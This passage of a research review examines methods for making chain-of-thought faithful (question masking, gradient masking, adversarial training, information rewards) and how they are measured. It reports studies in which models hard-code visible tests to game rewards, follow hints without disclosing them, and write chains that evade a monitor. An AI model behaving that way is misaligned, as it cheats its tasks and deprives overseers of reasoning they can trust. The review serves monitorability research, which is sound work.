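| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Trained | 89.8 → 87.4 | 74.8 → 74.8 | 64.0 → 62.8 | 40.2 → 42.8 |

The mask lowers the trained Llama's accuracy by 0.2 points on ARC-Easy and 2 points on ARC-Challenge, or one and ten questions out of 500. With 500 questions, the standard error is 1 to 1.5 points for the ARC scores and roughly 2 points for an accuracy of about 75%, so neither loss is clearly distinguishable from zero. Across all twelve comparisons of trained models, average accuracy is 74.93% without the mask and 74.88% with it, so a large average loss is unlikely on tests like these.

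Training seems to matter most for the DeepSeek model. Without it, the mask lowers accuracy by 4.8 points on ARC-Easy and 6.2 on ARC-Challenge. After training, the mask lowers accuracy by 2.4 points on ARC-Easy and not at all on ARC-Challenge. For the other two models, the mask lowers accuracy only slightly more before training than after.

Wang and colleagues instead support their claim about accuracy by comparing CASE with the most accurate competing method in each of the twelve settings, counting the untuned model as a competitor. These methods average 74.80%, almost the same as CASE. The comparison shows that CASE is competitive as a whole, but it doesn't separate the effect of the mask from the effect of fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge, for example, the CASE version of Llama beats the untuned model by 0.6 points, so the comparison doesn't show that adding the mask lowered its accuracy by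 two points.

### Where the faithfulness gains come from

CASE has the highest combined faithfulness score in all twelve settings, on average 37% above the best competitor. The combined score is the geometric mean of the four measures, with the direct effect subtracted from 1. These are the results for Llama on ARC-Challenge:

| Version | Filler tokens | Early answering | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Combined |
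|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.136 | 0.087 | 0.972 | 0.324 | 0.297 |
| Training only | 0.140 | 0.092 | 0.998 | 0.188 | 0.320 |
| Mask only | 0.560 | 0.295 | 0.978 | 0.028 | 0.630 |
| Training and mask | 0.624 | 0.292 | 0.984 | 0.008 | 0.650 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the mask. Training lowers the direct effect but barely changes the filler-token and early-answering scores. The mask also explains why CASE's gains carry over well to new data. The masked Llama has a combined score of 0.614 on ARC-Easy after training on StrategyQA, compared with 0.627 without any training.

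Some of this improvement follows from the design of the tests, because damage to the chain matters more when the predictor cannot fall back on the question. With the question visible, the trained Llama keeps 86% of its ARC-Challenge answers when dots replace the chain, presumably because it can answer most of the questions without one. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes the same pattern in a fact-checking task. Models averaged 0.82 without intermediate steps, and when they had steps, they often kept their answer after the researchers edited those steps.

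But the indirect effect was already 0.972 for the original Llama, meaning that even when it could see the question, the model nearly always changed its answer if the chain supported a different one. Its low filler-token score therefore shows that it did not need the chain rather than that it ignored it. As with FRODO, though, the model may have just copied an answer stated in the chain.

### Which parts of a question the predictor needs

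A chain of thought can contain all the right facts and still not determine the required output. In the fossil question, the predictor has to produce a letter, but the chain doesn't specify which letter stands for "environment". The chain also includes the time period, and only the options show that the choice is between the exact age and the environment. CASE therefore masks the question's wording and leaves the options visible.

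The options alone can reveal a lot about the answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models the options without the question, and all of them did better than chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The models sometimes picked an option for a superficial reason, such as being the odd one out, but they also tried to guess the missing question. When they did this on ARC and answered correctly, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time. Information in the options can therefore still bypass the chain in CASE, although much smaller models are probably worse at exploiting it.

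True/false questions have no such list of options, and the predictor needs to know which proposition it is judging. For example, one question that Paul and colleagues adapted from StrategyQA is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Neptune. If the reasoning chain is that both are sea gods with similar roles, it supports "true", but the same facts would support "false" if the question were whether the two gods have different roles. A predictor that can't see any of the question could therefore have good reasoning and still be unable to choose between "true" and "false".

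Wang and colleagues therefore mask only a share of the question's tokens on StrategyQA. They tested eleven settings with the trained Llama, including these:

| Question tokens masked | Accuracy (%) | Filler tokens | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.8 | 0.326 | 0.992 | 0.226 |
| 20% | 72.0 | 0.566 | 0.944 | 0.192 |
| 40% | 73.8 | 0.738 | 0.940 | 0.244 |
| 60% | 75.4 | 0.862 | 0.884 | 0.364 |
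| 70% | 73.0 | 0.896 | 0.848 | 0.428 |
| 80% | 76.6 | 0.930 | 0.834 | 0.480 |
| 90% | 73.8 | 0.930 | 0.808 | 0.546 |
| 100% | 71.4 | 0.950 | 0.746 | 0.650 |

CASE concludes that moderate masking helps and masking everything hurts, and it uses 80% masking in its main experiments. The evidence for a peak at 80% is weak. Accuracy is about three points lower at both 70% and 90%, which looks more like noise than a real optimum. The 76.6% accuracy at 80% masking is also the score in the main results, so CASE apparently chose the setting on the same questions it used to report accuracy. Average accuracy from 30% to 90% masking is 74.5%, which suggests a gain of about three points. With 80% masking, Qwen gained only 1.6 points and the DeepSeek model lost 1.2.

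The two ends of the sweep are more informative. Accuracy is 71.8% with the whole question visible and 71.4% with it hidden, a difference of two questions. So in practice the predictor rarely needed to read the proposition from the question. The chains may usually have restated it, or it may have reached the predictor in a form that a reader cannot see.

### Why the mask is not a text bottleneck

The mask prevents the model from attending to the question's internal states when it produces the answer, but it can still attend to the chain's states, which it computed with access to the question. The masked predictor therefore answers from those states and not from the chain's text alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and regard whatever the states carry as information that has passed through the chain, but someone who reads the chain sees only its words.

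Pearl gives a similar example about hiring. If a law forbade employers to ask about an applicant's gender, any remaining preference would have to work through the applicant's qualifications, provided the employer had no other indication of gender. In CASE, the chain's internal states may similarly indicate the hidden part of the question.

Experiments on other tasks show that this kind of leak occurs. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked the answer's direct access to the question in vision-language models. Accuracy fell only from 0.588 to 0.532, partly because tokens between the question and the answer had already copied the question's content. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model rated its confidence in an answer it had given. When the researchers stopped the rating from attending to the question and answer, only about 10% of ratings changed, because an intermediate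 token had already collected the relevant information.

The internal states of a chain of thought can also contain more information than its text. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer GSM8K problems with and without a chain of thought. Its accuracy was 84.6% with a chain and 8.7% without. They then copied the internal state of a single chain token into the run without a chain, trying many tokens and layers for each problem. At least one of these copies led to the right answer for 99.5% of problems, including some whose original chain was wrong.

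That figure exaggerates how much a single state contains. One success among many attempts was enough to count, the model could still see the problem, and some copied states prompted it to write out new reasoning. Random states of the same size reproduced about a fifth of the successes. Still, the experiment shows that a wrong chain's internal states can help the model reach the right answer, and a masked predictor can read those states.

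### Masking compared with deletion

Deleting the question and recomputing everything from the chain's text blocks this route. When Wang and colleagues tried this with the trained Llama, accuracy was 93.8% on ARC-Easy and 85.6% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 94.4% and 86.8% with the mask. They recommend the mask because it keeps the states that the model formed while it could see the question. But the differences in accuracy are three and six questions out of 500, well within sampling error. If they are real, they may come from information that a reader of the chain does not have.

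Wang and colleagues also report that the mask is much more faithful than deletion. The scores for ARC-Easy make this hard to believe:

| Question at answer time | Accuracy (%) | Filler tokens | Early answering | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 94.6 | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 |
| Deleted | 93.8 | 0.374 | 0.066 | 0.994 | 0.202 |
| Masked | 94.4 | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 |

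The direct effect is the share of answers that change when the question is changed and the chain is kept. Changing the question can't affect a predictor that never receives it, yet the reported direct effect is 20.2%, and 18.0% on ARC-Challenge. Random sampling can produce different answers from the same text, but it probably doesn't explain these figures, because the masked model samples in the same way and only 0.2% of its ARC-Easy answers changed.

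The filler-token score is just as odd. With the question deleted and the chain replaced by dots, the predictor should have little left except the options, yet it kept 62.6% of its answers, compared with 36.4% under the mask. Its original answers were 93.8% correct, so at least 56% of its answers in this test must have been right. That would match GPT-5's score from the options alone, which is unlikely for an 8-billion-parameter model, even one fine-tuned on ARC-Easy.

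Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between masking and deletion to the loss of the states computed while the question was visible. That loss could explain why answers get worse, but not why they still depend on a question that has been deleted. A likelier explanation is that some of these tests ran with the question still in the prompt, because the direct and indirect effects after deletion are close or identical to those with the question visible. Until someone repeats the tests, the faithfulness scores are not good evidence for preferring masking to deletion.

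### A direct effect that rises as the question disappears

On StrategyQA, the direct effect rises from 0.226 with no masking to 0.650 with full masking, although hiding more of the question should lower it. The effect also tends to rise in the other two models, with and without training. On ARC, by contrast, the mask brings the direct effect close to zero.

Wang and colleagues explain that hiding too much of the question makes it harder for the model to maintain its true/false decision. But uncertainty alone cannot account for the highest rate of changed answers, 65%. A predictor that guessed "true" or "false" each time would change its answer in about half of the cases, and with 500 questions, 65% is far above that.

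The chain's internal states offer a better explanation. To measure the direct effect, Wang and colleagues put a new question in front of the old chain. The chain's words stay the same, but the model processes them again with the new question in view, so their internal states change. Under full masking, the new question has almost no other way to influence the answer. Unless many of the changed answers were unreadable outputs, the states must have carried information about the new question, whose correct answer is different by design. The direct-effect measure would then be picking up an effect that runs through the chain's states.

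This would also fit the contrast with ARC, where a chain about fossils points to the same option whichever question precedes it, so small changes in its states matter little. In a true/false task, a trace of the new proposition may be enough to reverse the answer. It is unclear why the effect is so much weaker when the question is visible. Perhaps the trained model can then detect that the question and chain disagree, and follows the chain as it was trained to do on biased questions.

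A high direct effect on a true/false task is not necessarily a fault, because the answer should change when the new question reverses the proposition and the facts in the chain still apply.

Jia and colleagues avoid substitute questions by comparing a model's answer probabilities with and without a similar mask. This score isolates what the answer gains from reading the question directly. But when a model is almost certain of its answer, small differences in its certainty can change the score a lot.

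## Hiding the prompt only during training updates

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia and colleagues weaken the direct route from prompt to answer only while training adjusts the weights, so that the finished model relies on that route less. The model still sees the whole prompt whenever it writes its reasoning or answers. By contrast, Wang and colleagues mask the question when the model answers, and Viteri and colleagues remove it in both training and use. Jia and colleagues' deployed model is therefore an input-visible predictor, so it can still correct for a flawed chain of thought, or answer directly from the prompt even when its chain of thought is sound.

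The training is reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. For each prompt, the model writes several responses and the program scores them. An update then recomputes the probability of every token in those responses and changes the weights to make responses with above-average scores more likely. Suppose the prompt for the pens problem includes "A Stanford professor guessed 66". A response with empty working and the answer 66 gets full reward, and the update can make that answer more likely by strengthening the model's attention to the professor's number when it predicts the answer. Over many problems, such updates build a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the working.

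### Four changes to the update

The *update mask* stops answer tokens from attending to prompt tokens during the update. The response stays the same, but the model must predict its answer from the chain and the chain's internal states, as in CASE. The drawback is that the model could attend to the prompt when it wrote the answer, but the update evaluates the answer with that attention blocked.

The *gradient mask* avoids the mismatch by leaving the calculation alone and blocking only the learning signal. Let z be an attention score, and let G be 1 if the score links an answer token to a prompt token and 0 otherwise. Each score becomes

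sg(G × z) + (1 − G) × z,

where sg, for "stop gradient", keeps a number's value but makes the training software treat it as a constant. The answer still draws on the prompt, but the update can't directly strengthen that link. It can still do so indirectly, since the same weights also produce the scores between other tokens.

*CoT Gradient* restricts which positions can change the weights. A layer of the network multiplies the tokens' internal states X by a weight matrix W and adds a constant b. With m equal to 1 for chain tokens and 0 for all others, the layer computes

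(X × m) W + (X × (1 − m)) sg(W) + b.

This equals the usual XW + b, but only the chain positions can now change W. The answer's error still reaches those positions because the answer attends to the chain. *EKLAV* (2026) describes the same route in a method that trains only on answers. A reasoning token without a training target still influences later answer tokens, so the answer's error can adjust how the model processes that token. The paper adds that this alone does not make the answer depend on the reasoning when the model is used. CoT Gradient does not hide the prompt from either the chain or the answer at any point in the update.

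*FACT* (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training) makes the prompt less reliable. For each number in the prompt's internal states, it finds whether a small increase or decrease would raise the training loss, shifts the number that way by a fixed amount, and trains the model on the shifted states. In the experiments, the shift happens at the first layer, so it also affects the chain's internal states.

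None of the four methods rewards a chain for mentioning anything. Presumably they work because they train the direct route from prompt to answer less, so chains that contain the needed value lead to correct answers more often and are reinforced. Other methods change the reward instead. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards chains that help a second model predict the first model's outputs on altered inputs. The update-time methods don't need a second model, and a developer could in principle combine the two approaches.

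### Measuring the two routes

Jia and colleagues wanted measures that would work without a specially designed hint. For sufficiency, they give the chain to a separate reference model and calculate the entropy of its answer. For completeness and necessity, they first compare the model's answer probabilities under different attention masks:

KL-DE = KL( p(A | Q, R) ‖ p(A | R) )

KL-Nec = KL( p(A | Q, R) ‖ p(A | Q) )

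The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. KL-DE, for "direct effect", measures how much the answer distribution changes when a mask hides the prompt, and it should be low. KL-Nec measures the change when the mask hides the chain instead, and it should be high. If the model gives the answer 66 a probability of 90% with everything visible and 60% with the prompt masked, and the remaining probability goes to one other answer in both cases, KL-DE is about 0.23.

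The other measures use gradients to estimate how strongly a small change to each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the first layer, would affect the loss on the answer. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the summed sensitivity of all tokens, and Grad-Nec is the chain's share. The answer's own tokens account for the rest.

KL-DE's mask leaves the chain's internal states intact, so any prompt information they hold counts as coming through the chain. Grad-DE attributes the influence of that information to the prompt, because its gradient includes every path back to the prompt, even the path through those states. This attribution suits a reader who sees only the chain's words. But both gradient measures add up sensitivity over tokens, so a longer chain can raise Grad-Nec and lower Grad-DE even if no single token matters more.

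KL-DE becomes erratic when the model is nearly certain of its answer. It is then roughly −ln of the probability that the masked model assigns to the same answer. That is 6.9 for a probability of one in a thousand and 11.5 for one in a hundred thousand, although the masked model would almost never give the answer in either case. On a model trained to repair code, Jia and colleagues found that KL-DE depended strongly but non-monotonically on the entropy of the unmasked answer, while Grad-DE varied much more smoothly. They therefore rely mainly on the gradient measures.

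### A check against acknowledged hints

A test of the measures compared two models on hinted questions from GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and kept only cases where the hint changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint's influence. The chains did so in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3 as more faithful, but KL-Nec ranked it as less faithful because masking the chain changed its answers less.

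Jia and colleagues attribute this to an unidentified bias in KL-Nec. Their explanation about near-certain answers applies to KL-DE, not KL-Nec. The hint may be the cause, because it stays in the prompt when the mask hides the chain. A model that follows hints can then give the same answer without its chain, so KL-Nec will be low even if the chain discussed the hint openly.

It is also possible that KL-Nec was right. Acknowledgement rates measure completeness, and a model can accurately describe a hint's influence in a chain it does not need. If Qwen3 did this, the rates are weak evidence of necessity, and agreeing with them doesn't validate Grad-Nec. Also, two models give only one ranking, which a useless measure would get right half the time.

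Acknowledgement rates are an imperfect standard, because a chain that omits a hint can still pass other tests of faithfulness. In the version of their paper that includes reasoning models, Zaman and Srivastava report that, for some models, more than half of the chains that omitted the hint passed other tests.

A second problem is that some answers match a hint that did not cause them. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li et al., 2026) proves how far this can distort a detection rate. Let p₁ and p₀ be the rates at which a model gives the hinted answer with and without the hint, and let f = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. If a monitor detects the hint's role in a share d of the hinted answers, its detection rate for answers that the hint caused lies between (d + f − 1)/f and d/f, with both bounds restricted to the range from 0 to 1.

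Suppose the two models chose the hinted option a quarter as often without the hint as with it, so that f = 0.75. DeepSeek's 54.3% could then correspond to anything from 39% to 72%, and Qwen3's 89.4% to at least 86%. Qwen3 would still rank above DeepSeek, but the size of the gap would be uncertain.

### Hinted arithmetic

The first training experiment trained Gemma3-1B-IT, a one-billion-parameter model, on multiplication and division problems. Every prompt included a professor's guess, which was correct 75% of the time. A model could therefore score about 75% by copying the guess, and accuracy levelled off near that figure under standard training and most of the interventions. Under standard training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, though few of its reasoning chains contained the guessed number.

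All four interventions substantially raised the share of chains containing that number. CoT Gradient also gave much higher accuracy than the other methods on problems with wrong guesses, so it partly prevented the shortcut as well as exposing it. However, the share can overstate disclosure, because when the guess is correct, the number also appears in chains that solve the problem honestly or merely state the answer.

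A further test examined whether the answer depended on the number in the chain. Jia and colleagues changed the hinted value either in the chain or in the prompt, by reversing its sign, doubling it or replacing it with a random number, and measured how far the answer probabilities shifted. They combined the two shifts into

(shift from the chain − shift from the prompt) / (shift from the chain + shift from the prompt),

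which runs from −1, where only the prompt matters, to 1, where only the chain does. With standard training, the score became increasingly negative. With CoT Gradient and the two masking methods, it stayed near or above zero, and FACT improved on standard training less consistently. A model near zero is still about as sensitive to the number in the prompt as to the number in the chain, so much of the bypass can remain. A positive score may also reflect copying from the chain instead of reasoning.

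### Code repair

In the second experiment, Gemma3-4B-IT had to fix faulty programs. The prompt included some tests, and the reward depended on passing them. A model can pass by hard-coding a lookup table of the test inputs and their expected outputs, but such a program fails on hidden tests. Under every method, the pass rate approached 100% on the visible tests and levelled off at about 32% on the hidden ones, while lookup tables became more common. One prompt forbade hard-coding the test inputs, but the models from standard training and from three of the interventions all did it.

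After standard training, the chains almost never showed the lookup table, and the gradient mask did no better. The update mask, CoT Gradient and FACT made the table appear much more often, most consistently with CoT Gradient. The pattern was the same when a language model was used to check the chains for any open sign of the strategy. By that measure, nearly all hard-coded solutions were disclosed with CoT Gradient. Results with Gemma3-12B-IT were similar.

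Jia and colleagues do not explain why the gradient mask failed here after helping in arithmetic. It may have failed because, with this mask, the answer tokens can still attend to the tests during the update. Once the model has learned to copy the tests, it predicts the answer tokens with near certainty, so little learning signal flows through the chain. The update mask hides the tests, so the model has to find the same information in the chain.

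The more transparent chains mostly contain a draft of the answer. In a printed example, they start with ordinary remarks about the bug or about inputs the program can't handle, then give a "corrected version" containing the lookup table, without identifying it as a way to cheat the tests. The draft makes the chain highly sufficient and would help a monitor that reads only the chain, but it adds little for one that also reads the answer, because the table is there too.

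Under standard training, larger models' chains of thought can also omit such shortcuts. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, on deliberately flawed rewards. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured exceeding it. The chains mainly discussed staying within the limit, while the responses could be three times too long. Across three tasks, a monitor flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the reward.

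Yan and Hewitt address this by adding a description of what the reward favours to the training prompts. A language model writes the description, inferring it from earlier responses and their scores. The chains then discuss the reward more openly, and the two monitorability scores rise by 24 and 42 points on average.

### Transfer to unfamiliar hints

The first two experiments used the same kind of shortcut in training and testing. For the third, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of mathematics problems, without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 held-out problems. The model trained with CoT Gradient matched the accuracy of the model trained the standard way when there were no hints, and it followed wrong hints about as often.

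The difference was in how often responses that followed a hint acknowledged it. Acknowledgement became rarer as standard training went on. With CoT Gradient, explicit acknowledgement remained stable, and a looser measure of implicit mention levelled off at around 90%. If the looser measure counts any chain containing the hinted number, as in the arithmetic experiment, it is weak evidence, because a chain that ends by stating a hint-following answer must contain that number. The explicit rate is more convincing. CoT Gradient also produced more sufficient chains, as measured by the reference model's entropy, and its gradient measures shifted steadily from the prompt to the chain.

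The comparison left out both masking methods because of the computing resources they need. They work on the full table of attention scores, which has an entry for every pair of tokens, and the fast attention software that avoids storing this table did not support them. At the maximum lengths used for DAPO-Math, 1,024 tokens of prompt and 10,000 of response, the table has over 120 million entries for each attention head in each layer, about 15 times as many as in code repair. The comparison also left out FACT, so the evidence of transfer comes entirely from CoT Gradient, which never hides the prompt. That evidence may not extend to methods that do.

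As with PINTO and FRODO, nothing stops an unfamiliar hint from directly affecting the answer once the model is in use. To prevent this, a developer could add an answer-time mask like CASE's, but Jia and colleagues did not test that combination.

### Other ways to direct the learning signal

Several other papers also separate the learning signals for reasoning and answers, though none of them repeats these experiments. The closest is by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, who keep the prompt visible and reward chains for being informative. The model writes several chains and answers for each prompt, and the reward for pair i is

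[ln π(Aᵢ | Q, Rᵢ) − ln (average over k of π(Aᵢ | Q, Rₖ))] / length of Aᵢ.

An answer earns a high reward if it is likely after its own chain but unlikely after the others. If the question alone determines the answer, the answer is equally likely after every chain and the reward is zero. On average, the difference in the brackets estimates I(A; R | Q), the information about the answer that the chain adds to the question.

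This reward changes the weights only through the chain tokens. A penalty that acts only through the answer tokens limits how much training changes the answers that follow a given chain, which discourages the model from giving familiar wording a private meaning.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen2.5-7B model that they had first trained to exploit visible programming tests while evading a monitor. All figures are percentages.

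| Version | Exploits the tests | Passes held-out tests | Exploits flagged by the monitor | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Information reward only | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Information reward and penalty | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

Unlike the interventions in code repair, this training greatly reduced the cheating, mainly by making the model write chains that already led it to correct code. With the penalty, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining exploits.

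*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) covers the reverse arrangement, in which the reward applies only to the answer tokens, not the thinking tokens. After this training, the answers repeated less of the thinking. Shared wording is a poor measure of faithfulness, but the result fits the concern that training the answer separately can make it depend less on the stated reasons.

Directing the answer's training signal into the chain carries a different risk. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, rewarding safe-looking answers can also teach a model to write safe-looking chains. Its proposed remedies include removing the part of the update that reinforces chains for leading to such answers. CoT Gradient does nearly the opposite by concentrating learning on the chain. Jia and colleagues used no reward that penalised visible shortcuts, so the models in their experiments gained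 nothing by hiding them. Jia and colleagues did not test whether models would still disclose shortcuts under such a penalty.

Higher scores for dependence on the chain can also mislead. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that directly rewarding this dependence did not make reasoning more faithful. The paper suggests that a model can raise its score by depending on the presence of a reasoning passage, whatever the passage contains. Repeating training three times with a plain accuracy reward also produced larger differences between runs than there were between the two kinds of reward. Ranking CoT Gradient, FACT and the update mask would therefore require several training runs of each.
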